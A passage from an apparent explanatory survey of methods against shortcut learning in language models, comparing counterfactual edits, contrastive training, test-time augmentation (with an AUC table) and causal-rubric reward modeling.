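In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, ECF's gains on MNLI shrink to less than half a point, well within the variation between runs. With T5, another pretrained model, ECF lowered MNLI accuracy by about a point. Its gain on sentiment remained with RoBERTa but disappeared with BERT. Qiu and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's, but they also repeated their runs, which the original experiments did not do.

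In the inference columns, ECF's largest effect is on negation, where it gained 7.0 points with BERT and 5.9 with RoBERTa. The negation test measures reliance on a shortcut rather than use of a neglected feature. Both models scored close to models trained without edits, which again looks like a move back towards the originals. On MNLI, gradient supervision did better than ECF with both models, even though it favours edited features more strongly.

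PairCFR has the best scores on sentiment and MNLI. But with RoBERTa, contrastive training without edits scored within about half a point of it on both tasks and beat it on negation. Most of RoBERTa's improvement over ordinary training on edits may therefore come from the contrastive loss. The edits seem to matter more for BERT, where PairCFR beats contrastive training without edits by 1.9 points on sentiment and 3.2 on MNLI.

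Two further experiments complicate the explanation. When Qiu and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and merely put originals and revisions in the same batch, RoBERTa's accuracy on negation rose from 45.8% to 54.4%, nearly the whole of PairCFR's gain. Batching changes the order of the examples but not which features predict the label, so the weakness on negation can't come entirely from the content of the edits. (The same change slightly lowered T5's average on the inference tests.)

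The second experiment concerns neutral pairs, which PairCFR leaves out of the contrastive loss. BERT's average over the five inference tests was 53.5% with batching alone, 53.9% with a contrastive loss that included neutral pairs, and 55.6% with one that excluded them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that neutral pairs have too little in common for the model to find a pattern. Drawing them together may be harmful, but this has no obvious connection to how many features the editors covered.

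Other methods also train on groups of related examples. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference models were more robust after contrastive training on sets of edited pairs. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) re-analyses a 2021 reading comprehension experiment by Dua and colleagues, in which losses that compared related questions improved both accuracy and consistency.

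C2L, a 2022 method that *SALAD* uses as a baseline, replaces human edits with masking. It hides the words that most influence the classifier and trains the classifier to treat the masked text as different from the original. Because the classifier's behavior determines which words are masked, C2L can reinforce features the classifier already uses but is unlikely to help it learn features it makes little use of.

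### Editing the shortcut instead

Another approach changes the shortcuts and leaves the label-relevant features alone. In the linear model, a classifier trained on ordinary data gives every label-relevant feature its proper weight. Cancelling the shortcuts' influence at test time then gives 84.1% accuracy, the same as after complete edits, without anyone having to identify the label-relevant features. However, the cancellation has to cover all the shortcuts. Cancelling only half of the shortcut evidence gives 79.3% accuracy on data where the other half is uninformative.

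Matton and colleagues tested their version, counterfactual test-time augmentation, on six open language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a final sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect or expressed uncertainty. In the other, the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, and the shortcut was the person's gender. The researchers fine-tuned models on data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, with a similar skew for the maths task, then reversed the pattern in the test data.

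The method takes one version of each test text for every value of the shortcut and averages the predictions. With equal weights, the average cannot depend on the value in the original text. Under the researchers' assumptions, equal weights rank the examples as well as the best possible shortcut-free classifier, but the predicted probabilities may be inaccurate. Weighting each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text can correct this, if those text probabilities reflect the training data. The final method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled test texts and returns to equal weights if any check fails.

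The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards. Balanced training is fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

| Task and fine-tuning | Reversed: unaided | Reversed: Select-CTTA | Reversed: balanced training | As in training: unaided | As in training: Select-CTTA |
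|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.961 | 0.725 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.964 | 0.676 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.992 | 0.945 |

Select-CTTA matched balanced training almost exactly on occupations. On maths, it did better than balanced training when the models had learned to predict the whole text, but worse when they had learned to predict only the answer. On data where the shortcut still held, models did better without Select-CTTA, by a wide margin on maths. Without any fine-tuning, the method raised the score on reversed data from 0.113 to 0.609 for maths and from 0.762 to 0.792 for occupations.

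Someone has to know the shortcut and its possible values, and also be able to edit it. Editing was easy in both of these cases, since a simple rule replaced the opinion sentence, while Claude Opus rewrote the biographies and Claude Sonnet checked them. Word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis would be much harder to change without affecting the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* automates part of the search for shortcuts by finding phrases that appear unusually often with one label, but a strong association doesn't show whether a phrase is a shortcut or bears on the answer.

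*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines both kinds of training data for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. A language model edits one label-relevant attribute of an answer at a time. Because such an edit can change a shortcut by accident, the method also adds pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. A reward model that favours bullet points regardless of content gets these ties wrong, so nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance. However, the method needs a list of label-relevant attributes, and its edits can cover only those.
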